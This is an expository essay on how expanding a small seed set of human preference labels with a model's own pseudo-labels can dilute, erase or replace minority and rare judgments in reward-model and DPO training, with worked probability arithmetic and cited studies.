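# Whose preferences survive when a small set of human judgments is expanded by self-labeling

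## How a small set of human judgments is expanded by a model's own labels

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human preferences. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer trains a model on many such picks. Since people's time is expensive, some developers collect only a small number of picks, called the seed set. They train a model on it, have that model pick the winners in a much larger set of comparisons, and train again on the model's picks. This is self-labeling, also known as self-training or pseudo-labeling. The question is what happens to judgments that only a few people held, or that came up only a few times, in the seed set.

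In MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judge every pair of responses, one prompt is a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace is better for a gift. One response lists factors to consider and is 356 words long. The other is 53 words long and amounts to "it depends on the person". *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses this pair as an example of people disagreeing about length. Suppose that three of the annotators preferred the short response and one preferred the long one.

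### From votes to scores

Before training, the developer turns the four votes into a label. A hard label records only the winner, here the short answer. A soft label records the split as probabilities, 75% short and 25% long. According to Zhang and colleagues, taking the majority vote is standard practice, so the label is usually hard. This removes the fourth annotator's preference from the data before a model labels anything.

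The developer next trains a reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and returns a score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that people prefer response A to response B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The probability that one answer wins over another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. If the short necklace answer scores 2.1 and the long one 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and the short answer wins with probability 0.75. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5.

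Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. With the soft label, the best fit is a score difference of 1.1, and a larger difference makes the fit worse. With the hard label, a larger difference always improves the fit. A difference of 3 gives the winner a probability of 95%, and a difference of 5 gives it more than 99%. In practice, the same model also has to fit thousands of other comparisons, which limits the difference, but the hard label still favors making it larger.

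### The loop

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a simple form of the loop. They train a model on the seed set, then use it to give each pair in a large unlabeled set a hard pseudo-label, which is the model's own choice of winner. After discarding pairs where the model's probability for its choice is below a threshold (0.8 in their experiments), they add the rest to the human-labeled pairs and train again. The new model then relabels the unlabeled set to start the next round. Their model reads both responses at once and outputs the letter of the better one instead of using Bradley-Terry scores, but a probability threshold works the same way. They filter the labels because, they argue, training on all of them would produce a model that performs like the old one.

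Suppose the unlabeled data contains a similar pair, about a gold or a silver watch, again with a long and a short answer. A reward model that learned the 75% split gives the short answer a probability below the 0.8 threshold, so the pair is dropped. A reward model that learned 95% from the majority label exceeds the threshold, so the pair enters the next round labeled as a win for the short answer. In both cases, the preference of the 25% who favored the long answer is lost. The threshold is meant to filter out the model's mistakes, but it can also remove pairs that people disagree about, because the model's confidence can be low for either reason.

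A reward model only scores text. The model that writes the responses is the policy, and the older recipe trains the policy to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves, so that winners gain probability relative to losers, with a fixed earlier copy of the policy (the reference model) as the baseline. Apart from a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt meet, a response's score is then

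r = β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

and the difference between two scores goes into the same logistic formula. The developer sets β. At a value of 0.1, a 75% preference for the short necklace answer means that its probability has grown about 59,000 times as much as the long answer's. This sounds absurd, but if the long answer's probability stays put, it only requires each of the 53 words to become about 23% likelier.

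A DPO-trained policy contains its own scoring rule, so it can also label its own responses. *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes two responses to a new prompt, and the winner is the one whose probability has risen more relative to the original model. The method keeps every pair, with no threshold, but softens the label to 90% against 10% for the 10% of pairs where confidence is lowest. The softened label reflects the model's doubt, not how many people disagreed.

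The methods also differ in how long they train on the human labels. He and colleagues put them back into the training data every round. Kim and colleagues train on the seed set once and afterwards only on the policy's own labels, so whatever the model learned from the seed set has to survive in its weights. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label single responses as good or bad by a score cutoff. Their training starts with all the weight on the human comparisons and shifts it toward the pseudo-labels, until the human comparisons can count for as little as their share of the data. This should matter for a dissenting vote, because a model can relearn a label that comes back every round but trains on a one-time seed label only at the start.

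### Why developers do it, and how small the seed can be

Developers expand a small set of human judgments with a model's own labels mainly because human judgments are expensive. Lee and colleagues estimate that one human comparison takes an expert 5 to 10 minutes and costs $10 to $30. At those prices, 60,000 comparisons cost between $600,000 and $1.8 million, and 2,000 cost between $20,000 and $60,000. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. A language model, by contrast, can write as many responses as the developer wants at little cost. It is hard to know how much commercial developers rely on self-labeling, because Lambert writes that the balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and AI labels often come from a different, stronger model.

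Kim and colleagues start from a seed of 2,000 labeled comparisons, 3.3% of a 60,000-sample version of the UltraFeedback dataset. The model then labels its own responses to 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts over three rounds, producing 29 labels for every seed label. They also try seeds as small as 0.8%, or about 480 comparisons. In *Stackelberg Self-Annotation*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reuse the 2,000-label setup and warn that errors in self-made labels can compound from round to round.

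The seed labels that both papers describe as human actually come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), a dataset in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model, scored the responses. GPT-4's scores overlap with human preferences. A reward model that Cui and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback alone picked the human favorite in 65% to 68% of pairs on four human-labeled datasets. The 2,000-label setup is therefore a fair test of how far a small set of labels can spread, but no one in that seed set was outvoted, which limits what it can show about minorities.

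### Who counts as a minority

"Minority" can mean at least three things here, and they call for different remedies.

The fourth necklace annotator saw the same two responses as the others and was outvoted. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to taste or vague prompts, and a smaller share to annotators' errors. Advice on necklaces has no correct length, so a hard label is wrong for somebody whichever response it favors, and only a record of the split represents the annotators faithfully. A reward model that is better at predicting the majority doesn't solve this problem.

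**Criteria for rare prompts.** Some criteria rarely apply, though everyone may agree on them when they do. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. A seed set of 2,000 randomly drawn messages would contain one such message on average, and about 37% of such seed sets would contain none. Some replies to such a message are clearly better than others, so a correct label may well exist. But the clinicians who rated responses on mental health topics for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some raters are outvoted in some of these cases too.

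**The first model can predict badly for some groups.** *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of responses in mainstream American English and on the same pairs translated into African American Language. Accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average, though some of the drop may reflect awkward text, because the translations came from automatic rules. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that revealed the PIN. When it was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored the reply with the PIN higher. Both prompts make the same request and have the same right answer, so this is an error that better data could fix. In a self-labeling loop, a weakness like this would put more wrong pseudo-labels on one group's prompts than on another's, and the next model would then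 train on them.

The same person can be in more than one of these positions. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a method that fixes the iPhone error by making the model more accurate and more confident could also erase the necklace split.

### What can happen to a minority judgment

In the necklace example, the seed set could have kept the fourth annotator's vote as a 25% share for the long answer. After several rounds, that judgment is *preserved* if the model still gives the long answer a share of about 25%. It is *diluted* if the share has dropped to, say, 10%, and *erased* if the model behaves as it would have without that vote. For a rare criterion, the test is whether the policy still applies it on the few prompts where it matters.

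A tendency the model had before training on the seed set can also replace the human judgment. Reward models start out as ordinary language models, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) shows that they inherit values from them. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", while one built on Meta's Llama, by the same developer with the same preference data, gave them to "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Offsetting it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, and with a third model family, Qwen, a gap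 remained even at that size.

A seed set of 2,000 is fifty times smaller than that. The experiments used small models, one-word answers and only two kinds of value, so the 100,000 figure may not carry over to advice about necklaces. Still, where a seed set contains little information about a question, the base model's existing tendency probably determines the answer. Adding 58,000 pseudo-labels is unlikely to change this, because the model that produces them already has that tendency.

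Replacement is easy to miss. If the base model already favored long answers, the final model might give the long necklace answer its 25% for reasons unrelated to the fourth annotator. One way to check is to repeat the process from a different base model with the same seed set and see whether the 25% changes.

Repeating the process with the same base model and a *different* seed set tests for path dependence. A process is path dependent when its final result depends on the first labels or on early chance events, even though the later procedure is the same. For example, two developers could each draw 2,000 messages at random and then follow identical steps, but only one draw might include a message about suicide. If the model produces every later label, no person supplies what the other seed set lacked. If the two final models still treat such messages alike, the process was not path dependent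 on this point.

Kim and colleagues ran their method from three different random seed sets. After two rounds, win rates against GPT-4 ranged only from 19.7% to 20.1%, but length-adjusted win rates ranged from 13.8% to 16.4%. These results are mildly reassuring about average quality, but they provide very little evidence about minority judgments. The benchmark has 805 prompts, and a criterion that matters for one prompt in 2,000 would more likely than not be missing from a random sample of that size.

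## What disagreement the human seed set contains

Self-labeling adds no new human judgments, so it matters how much disagreement the seed set contains and how much of it developers lose before the model starts labeling.

### How often annotators disagree

MultiPref contains roughly 10,000 pairs, and its annotators can call a tie or mark a preference as slight or significant. Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as contested when the annotators disagreed about the winner, leaving out pairs where every vote was a tie or a slight preference. By that count, 39% were contested, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2, a similar dataset with 12,000 pairs and three to five annotators per pair.

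These percentages depend on how the annotators gave their answers. HelpSteer2's annotators scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues inferred a preference from the difference, treating one point as slight and two or more as significant. Counting only pairs with significant preferences on both sides reverses the order, with 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2. This stricter count is probably the better guide to serious disagreement. At these rates, a seed set of 2,000 pairs would contain 220 to 300 such disagreements.

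Zhang and colleagues also read samples of contested pairs and assigned causes, sometimes several to one pair. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. About a fifth of the sampled pairs in each dataset had a vague prompt, and 14% in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 involved errors in a response that annotators missed or weighed differently. Some disputes are about more than style. One MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet; one response says there are none, and the other lists some.

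### What a majority vote removes

Suppose that 25% of people prefer the long answer to questions like the one about necklaces, and that a developer collects labels on many such pairs. With one randomly chosen annotator per pair, about 25% of the labels favor the long answer. With a majority vote, the long answer wins about 16% of the time with three annotators, 10% with five, and 3% with eleven. Developers add annotators to make labels more reliable, and this works when a question has a right answer, but on a question of taste it makes the minority's preference less likely to appear in the labels.

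Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that the same user may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style, and then gets a model that suits them on none of these.

Some developers discard contested pairs instead of settling them by majority vote. According to Zhang and colleagues, the original HelpSteer2 release left out pairs with high disagreement. A majority vote keeps the pair and one side's judgment of it. If the pair is discarded, the model has to predict what people think of it from other pairs.

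Gârbacea argues that a reward model built on aggregated preferences can't distinguish full agreement from an even split. In principle, a Bradley-Terry model trained on individual votes could, because an even split should give both responses the same score. Zhang and colleagues trained such a model, and it was less confident than one trained on majority labels. On MultiPref pairs where nobody rejected the majority's choice, it gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.67, compared with 0.79 for the majority-label model.

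But it didn't become less confident about the contested pairs in particular. If a model's score differences were unrelated to disagreement, a strongly contested pair would get a smaller difference than a pair that wasn't strongly contested in half of all comparisons. On MultiPref, this happened in 46% of comparisons for the model trained on majority labels and 44% for the model trained on every vote.

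On this evidence, developers can't rely on a confidence threshold to keep one-sided labels for contested pairs out of the next round.

Reward models that predict a spread as well as an average for each response did better. The best version on MultiPref scored 62% on the same test and picked the preferred response as accurately as before. The individual votes therefore contain usable information about disagreement, though 62% is still closer to chance than to reliable detection.

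Using an AI judge in place of annotators doesn't capture their disagreement. The judge that Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs that annotators disagreed on and 73% of those they agreed on. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge favored the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A seed set labeled by one AI model, as UltraFeedback was, would mostly record one side of such disputes.

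### Preferences that no candidate response expresses

Annotators can only choose among the responses they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some users would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, a religious annotator picks the better secular reply, and the record contains only that choice.

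To see how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, using nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three were written to sit at the two ends and the middle of a scale of values, and the fourth was a Llama model's default response. The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other runs from "survival" values (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

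In every country, people's choices were spread widely over both scales, with the largest group near the middle. The researchers had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used an AI judge to place the answers on the scales. In English, nearly all of the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of people scored at least as high on both scales as the lowest-scoring models. The main analysis leaves out the occasions when somebody chose the default Llama response, so the 41% doesn't measure how many people current models satisfy. Still, the comparison shows that a preference can be common among people and nearly absent from the responses they get to compare.

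Drawing more responses from the same model is an inefficient fix. If a model writes a religious reply to the grieving user 5% of the time, four independent draws would include at least one such reply only about 19% of the time. Zhang, Milli and colleagues found that sets of four responses included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged across models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, didn't consistently help.

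Their alternative is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking a single model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". Traditional responses then appeared in 60% of the sets and survival-oriented ones in 53%.

The researchers tested whether this changes what a model can learn, using prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between people from many countries and 21 language models. An AI judge chose whichever response better matched a given value, such as traditional values, and they trained models on its choices. With independently drawn responses, even when these came from 21 different models, the trained models beat the original at expressing that value about half the time, which is no better than chance. With negatively correlated responses from one model, the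 trained models won about 70% to 90% of the time.

The same AI judge picked the training labels and scored the results, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the method captures real people's preferences. But the judge applied the same standard in every condition and only the candidate responses differed, so even a perfectly consistent annotator with traditional values would have taught the model almost nothing by choosing among the ordinary candidates.

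Zhang, Milli and colleagues later used the new sampling method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons. For self-labeling, a diverse seed set is not enough on its own. In methods like Kim and colleagues', the policy writes both of the responses it then labels, so if both are secular, it cannot label a religious one as preferred.

### Rare cases that the sample misses

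A seed set can also miss a judgment because no prompt in it calls for that judgment, as with the messages about suicide. If 2% of prompts involve some rare criterion and a developer draws 50 prompts at random for the seed set, the chance that none of them involves it is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

If two developers each draw 50 prompts, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of them gets an example of the criterion, so path dependence can begin with the draw.

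People may also disagree about the rare cases. If 25% of people hold a minority judgment about them, and one random annotator labels each pair, that judgment shows up in only 0.5% of the labels.

| Seed set size | Expected rare prompts | Chance of no rare prompt | Expected minority labels on them | Chance of no minority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 36% | 0.25 | 78% |
| 200 | 4 | 1.8% | 1 | 37% |
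| 2,000 | 40 | almost 0 | 10 | almost 0 |

A seed set of 200 will almost certainly contain the rare criterion, but in only four examples on average, and about 24% of such sets would contain two or fewer. Those are very few examples for a model to learn a rule from, especially if they differ in other ways. One wrong label could make up a quarter or half of the evidence.

A developer who knows about a rare criterion can add prompts that involve it, so random sampling is a problem mainly for criteria that nobody thought to look for. Using more annotators per prompt wouldn't help with those, because the extra annotators would judge the same prompts.

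### Whether the dissent is a real preference

The discussion so far has treated a dissenting vote as worth keeping. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training on preferences. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. People also form opinions on the spot, depending on the wording or on whatever comes to mind.

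Some annotators rate the same content inconsistently. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, in which a user says "Hello" and a chatbot offers help, on three occasions and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the annotator had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had made one up on the spot in 32%. These percentages cover only inconsistent ratings, so they don't show how much of a whole dataset is noise.

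PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, is a better guide. It includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to make the same request in different words. When one person rated both prompts in a pair, the ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. Raters were mostly fairly consistent, but 17% is a lot of noise if the goal is to preserve a minority of only 25%.

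Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so this filtering shifts the labels toward stricter judgments.

One reason to be careful with this result is that the filter measures how much a person's ratings vary across *different* prompts on one theme, compared with how much that person's ratings vary in general. Someone who rates a mild prompt about self-harm at 20 and a severe one at 95 may have a very clear view, but the filter treats the difference as inconsistency. It might therefore remove people who draw distinctions and keep people who rate everything on a theme as harmful.

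The paper's appendix also describes a simulation with panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when panels included only the more consistent half, and for 11 when they included only the less consistent half. Because excluding the more consistent annotators also changed verdicts, some of the changes probably come from having different panelists judge borderline prompts rather than from removing noise.

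Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue the opposite in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They separate mistakes, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, from legitimate variation, which they say developers should preserve for its own sake ("Selbstzweck" is German for an end in itself). They compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote but still publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer who needs one label per pair can likewise keep and release every annotator's vote.

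Xu and colleagues rely on *Diverging Preferences* for evidence that variation is legitimate. In that paper, Zhang and colleagues found that errors explain fewer than a quarter of disagreements, but they reached that figure by reading contested pairs and looking for plausible reasons to disagree, without asking the annotators again. A particular annotator may have chosen at random even when there are good reasons to disagree about a pair.

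We can't tell from the votes alone whether annotators disagree with each other or are each undecided. In the necklace example, three annotators might always prefer the short answer and one always the long. Or all four might be undecided, each picking the short answer 75% of the time, which would produce the same three-to-one split about 42% of the time. A soft label of 75% is a fair summary in both cases, but only in the first is there a person the final model could fail to serve.

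To find out whether the fourth annotator really prefers the long answer, the developer could show them the same two answers a week later, in the opposite order, and then the similar pair about watches. The preference is probably real if they choose the long answer each time, but not if they choose whichever answer appears first.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, and estimate that 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 job. They also want at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which is harder to reach with a small seed set. Repeating 5% to 8% would give 11 to 18 repeats for each MultiPref annotator, who labeled about 225 items, but only 4 to 6 for each HelpSteer2 annotator, who labeled about 75. A developer could have fewer people label more items each, but the seed set would then represent fewer people.

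Repeating a comparison also fails to identify annotators who read the question differently but consistently. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both would pass every repeat test. Written explanations can reveal the difference, and annotators gave them for 44% of the comparisons in Community Alignment. For example, a dissenter who writes that the short necklace answer gave them no useful information has a preference about length, while one who writes that they were looking for the names of shops has probably misread the task.

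I think the case for keeping dissent is stronger than the case for filtering it in advance, because a developer can discount unreliable votes later but can't recover discarded votes from the majority label.

### Whose opinions the resulting reward models match

Reward models show some of what survives this stage, since they learn from labels like these and then do the labeling. Yang (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven open reward models with American survey respondents from 60 demographic groups, on 493 questions with ordered answers. For each question, Yang turned a reward model's scores for the possible answers into percentages that sum to 100%, and compared them with the percentages of a group that chose each answer. The measure is

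alignment = average over questions of (1 − distance / largest possible distance)

where 1 is a perfect match. The distance counts how far one would have to move the percentages along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. With four answers from "very good" to "very bad", the largest possible distance is 3 steps. If a reward model gives them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and a group gives them 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the distance is 1 step and the alignment is 0.67.

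The reward models matched people from the American South with less formal education best, and certain religious groups and people with more extreme political views relatively poorly. Some models matched people much better overall than others did, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). Telling a reward model which group to answer for barely improved the match.

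The good match with less educated Southerners is surprising, since Gârbacea cites evidence that language models lean toward liberal, educated and Western opinions. The measure may partly explain it. A reward model that scores every answer similarly produces nearly equal percentages, which are closest to those of groups whose members disagree among themselves. A group with strong shared views would therefore look poorly matched even if the reward model favored no answer. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and choosing a survey answer differs from choosing between two chatbot responses.

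A good match with the whole population wouldn't rule out problems for groups either. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give an example in which two groups of equal size choose answer A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model predicts the reverse. The model is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group, but its overall prediction of 50% is correct. Checking each group separately would reveal the errors, but each estimate would be less certain because it would rest on fewer respondents.

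Newer reward models still have this problem. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) finds that leading models avoid racial and religious stereotypes but prefer gender and occupational stereotypes, and that these opposite biases cancel out in the overall score. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) tested one recent reward model on prompts that differed only in the person they described. The model scored the same response higher when that person was white or male.

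How much this last bias affects self-labeling depends on the method. If the labeler compares two responses to the same prompt, a bonus that depends only on the prompt raises both scores equally and cancels out. If it labels single responses good or bad using a score cutoff, as Lee and colleagues' method does, the same bonus could raise a response above the cutoff for one user and not for another.

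## Theory: what repeated labeling does to a minority share

Even if a seed set records disagreement accurately, later rounds of self-labeling can remove it. How much they remove depends largely on the rule that turns the model's predictions into labels. Simple arithmetic is enough to compare the common rules.

Suppose every comparison is like the one about necklaces. 70% of people prefer the short answer, 30% prefer the long one, and nothing in the prompt reveals who is asking. The developer has 2,000 comparisons, each labeled by one annotator, with 1,400 labels for the short answer and 600 for the long one. A model trained on these comparisons then labels 58,000 new ones. The table shows the long answer's share of the training labels after many rounds. This share depends on whether the developer puts the human labels back in every round, as He and colleagues do, or uses them only at the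 start, as Kim and colleagues do.

| Labeling rule | Human labels in every round | Human labels only at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 1% | 0% |
| Soft labels, accurate model | 30% | 30% |
| Hard labels with a 0.8 threshold, accurate model | 30%, all from the human labels | No labels left on these pairs |
| Hard labels with a 0.8 threshold, overconfident model | 1% | 0% |
| Labels drawn at random from the model's probabilities | Varies around 30% | Eventually 0% in 70% of runs and 100% in the rest |

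### Hard labels, soft labels and thresholds

With hard labels, all 58,000 pseudo-labels go to the short answer, because the model gives it a 70% probability of being preferred on every pair. The long answer has only its 600 human labels, which are 1% of the 60,000 total. A model that fits these labels well gives the short answer a 99% probability, and the score difference between the two answers grows from 0.85 to 4.6. This happens in the first round, so stopping early doesn't prevent it.

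Giving the human labels more weight restores only part of the long answer's share. If each human label counted 29 times, so that human labels and pseudo-labels had equal total weight, the share would be 15%. No weight brings it back to 30% while the hard pseudo-labels stay in the data.

The ratio of seed labels to pseudo-labels can be less extreme in practice than 2,000 to 58,000. One of He and colleagues' runs, with Google's small Gemma-2B model, started from 175,000 seed comparisons. Pseudo-labels made up 43.5% of its training data in the first round and about 57% later. Even if every pseudo-label went against a minority with 30% of the seed labels, the minority's share of the training data would fall only to about 13%.

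Soft labels avoid the problem if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. Each pseudo-label then gives the long answer 30%, so its average share stays at 30%. But even slight overconfidence compounds. If each round of training made the score difference 20% too large, the long answer's share would drop from 30% to 11% in five rounds.

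Soft labels also copy the first model's mistakes. If only 20 of the seed comparisons were about gifts, the share of votes for the long answer would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. A model that learned a 20% share from them would repeat it in thousands of pseudo-labels, and the larger dataset would contain no new information about what people prefer.

With a threshold of 0.8, a calibrated model drops pairs like the necklace one instead of mislabeling them, so they become a smaller part of the data. Suppose that only a tenth of all comparisons are contested and that the model is confident about the rest. The 200 contested human labels then make up 10% of the seed set but 0.4% of the expanded training data. These labels are still split 70 to 30, but the model's scores for necklace answers may now depend more on what it learns from other pairs. If long answers usually win in those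 other pairs, the long necklace answer could also score higher because of its length, rather than because some people wanted it.

Even a well-trained model can exceed the threshold, because majority votes in the seed set already exaggerate a 70 to 30 split. With five annotators per pair, a model perfectly calibrated to the resulting labels gives the short answer a probability of 84%, and every similar pair then enters the next round as a win for the short answer. With three annotators the probability is 78%, just under the threshold, so two extra annotators per pair could be enough to remove the minority view.

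In the Gemma-2B run, the number of pseudo-labels above the threshold rose from about 135,000 in the first round to 231,000 in the second. He et al. attribute this to the model's growing confidence. The count would rise whether the model had learned to judge more pairs correctly or had become overconfident on contested ones.

### Loss by chance when labels are random draws

A developer could also draw each label at random, so that a 70% prediction for the short answer produces that label 70% of the time. This preserves the minority's 30% share on average, but with 100 labels per round, the long answer might get 27 or 34 labels instead of 30. If the next model learns only from those labels, it starts from the new share, and nothing moves it back toward 30%. Once the long answer gets no labels in a round, a model that copies the frequencies will never choose it again.

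Geneticists use the same mathematics, called the Wright-Fisher model, for gene variants in a population where each generation is a random sample of the one before. One variant eventually takes over, and *Population genetics* (2024), an introduction for physicists, explains that each variant's chance of doing so equals its starting frequency. The average share over many runs never changes, so if a view starts at 30% and every run ends at 0% or 100%, 30% of runs must end at 100%. The minority view therefore disappears in 70% of runs and replaces the majority view in the other 30%.

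Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applies this model to chains of AI models that train on each other's output. Diversity here is the probability that two randomly chosen labels differ, which is 42% for a 70 to 30 split. With n labels per round,

expected diversity after t rounds = starting diversity × (1 − 1/n)^t

It halves in about 69 rounds with 100 labels per round and in about 40,000 rounds with 58,000 labels, which is far more rounds than anyone would run. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) similarly concludes that instability in text comes from finite samples and fades as the corpus grows, though rare forms remain easy to lose.

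For a rare criterion, however, n is the number of labels on the prompts where the criterion applies. If it applies to one prompt in 2,000, n is only 29, out of 58,000 labels in total. Expected diversity then halves in about 20 rounds, and after three rounds a 30% share would typically have moved about 14 percentage points up or down.

Real networks don't copy frequencies exactly. In Gilestro's experiments, networks that generate sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen, so they lost diversity more slowly than the formula predicts. A network that generates images favored its most common outputs and lost diversity faster. A preference model also generalizes between prompts, so its 29 labels on a rare topic don't drift independently of the rest. The formula is more useful for judging when chance could matter than for predicting a particular run.

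Putting the human labels back in every round guarantees the long answer at least 600 of the 60,000 labels, so its share can't reach zero. If chance reduced the share to 1%, each later round would close, on average, a thirtieth of the remaining gap to 30%, bringing the share to about 2% after one round and 3% after two.

Very few human labels are enough to preserve most of the diversity. Gilestro shows that if each round includes m new samples of real data, diversity settles at about 2m/(2m + 1) of its level in the real data, as long as m is much smaller than the number of samples from the model. One real sample per round preserves about two thirds of the diversity and ten preserve about 95%, whether the model adds 200 samples or two million.

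That result assumes new real data in every round, whereas a seed set contains the same labels each time. Repeating the calculation for a fixed set gives the same approximate formula, but the fixed labels preserve the diversity of the seed set rather than that of the population. Ten fixed labels, three of them for the long answer, work about as well as ten new ones. If a criterion has only one example in the seed set, there is no diversity to preserve, and keeping that label would move the model toward one annotator's view in every round and gradually remove everyone else's.

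New samples also give a developer another chance to find what the first sample missed. A criterion that applies to one prompt in 2,000 has only about a 5% chance of being absent from all three samples of 2,000 prompts, compared with 37% for one sample. Gilestro's simulations suggest that targeting data collection at particular topics works much better than repeating it. In a test with 1,000 items in ten topics, using all the real data on one topic preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while spreading the same amount over all ten preserved 7%.

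### When the prompt reveals the rare criterion

Suppose instead that 1% of prompts ask for a thorough explanation, and that everyone prefers the long answer to those. Because everyone agrees, a hard label can be correct. A model that has learned to recognize such requests labels all 580 of them in the new data correctly, and its confidence can exceed the threshold. The long answer keeps its share of the labels, even under the rule that cuts the necklace minority to 1%.

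The first model may not have learned this, since the seed set contains only about 20 such prompts. Suppose it labels a fraction q of the 580 correctly, and the next model gives every such prompt the answer that most of the labels favor. Then 20 + 580q of the 600 labels are correct, so the next model is always right if q is above about 48% and always wrong if q is lower. Two developers whose first models were right 45% and 52% of the time would end up with models that were right 0% and 100% of the time.

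Real models don't treat a whole category of prompts this uniformly, so the change would be less abrupt. But path dependence can arise this way without any random draws after the seed set. Giving the human labels more weight also helps more here than in the necklace case, because these human labels are all correct. Counting each of them five times would lower the tipping point from 48% to 41%.

### Iterated learning and the base model's tendencies

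The calculations so far assume that the first model's tendencies come only from the labels. A pretrained model already has tendencies of its own, and there is a theory about what happens to them when each model in a chain learns from the one before it.

Iterated learning, a theory from research on how languages evolve, describes a chain in which each learner studies data from the previous learner and then produces data for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed learners that follow Bayes' rule. Such a learner starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before it sees any data, and updates the prior to a posterior after seeing the data. It then picks a hypothesis at random according to the posterior and uses it to generate data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that, under fairly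 mild conditions, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to its prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw, because the prior influences every step and the original data enter only once.

In one example, two languages agree on half of all objects. Each learner hears one utterance, which is wrong 5% of the time, and has a prior of 60% for the first language. If the first learner speaks the second language, the chance that a later learner speaks the first language rises to 50% after two more learners and 56% after three, and continues toward the 60% prior.

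Convergence is slower when each model is trained on more data. Suppose the base model's prior gives the long necklace answer 10%, and this prior counts as much as 2,000 labels. Training on the 2,000 human labels then produces a model at 20%, halfway between the prior's 10% and the labels' 30%. If each later model starts again from the base model and is trained only on 58,000 pseudo-labels from its predecessor, the long answer's share falls toward 10%, reaching 15% after about 20 rounds. With 2,000 pseudo-labels per round, it reaches 15% after one round.

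If the human labels are reused in every round, the share stays at 20% regardless of the number of pseudo-labels, because the pseudo-labels only repeat what the previous model learned from the human labels and the prior.

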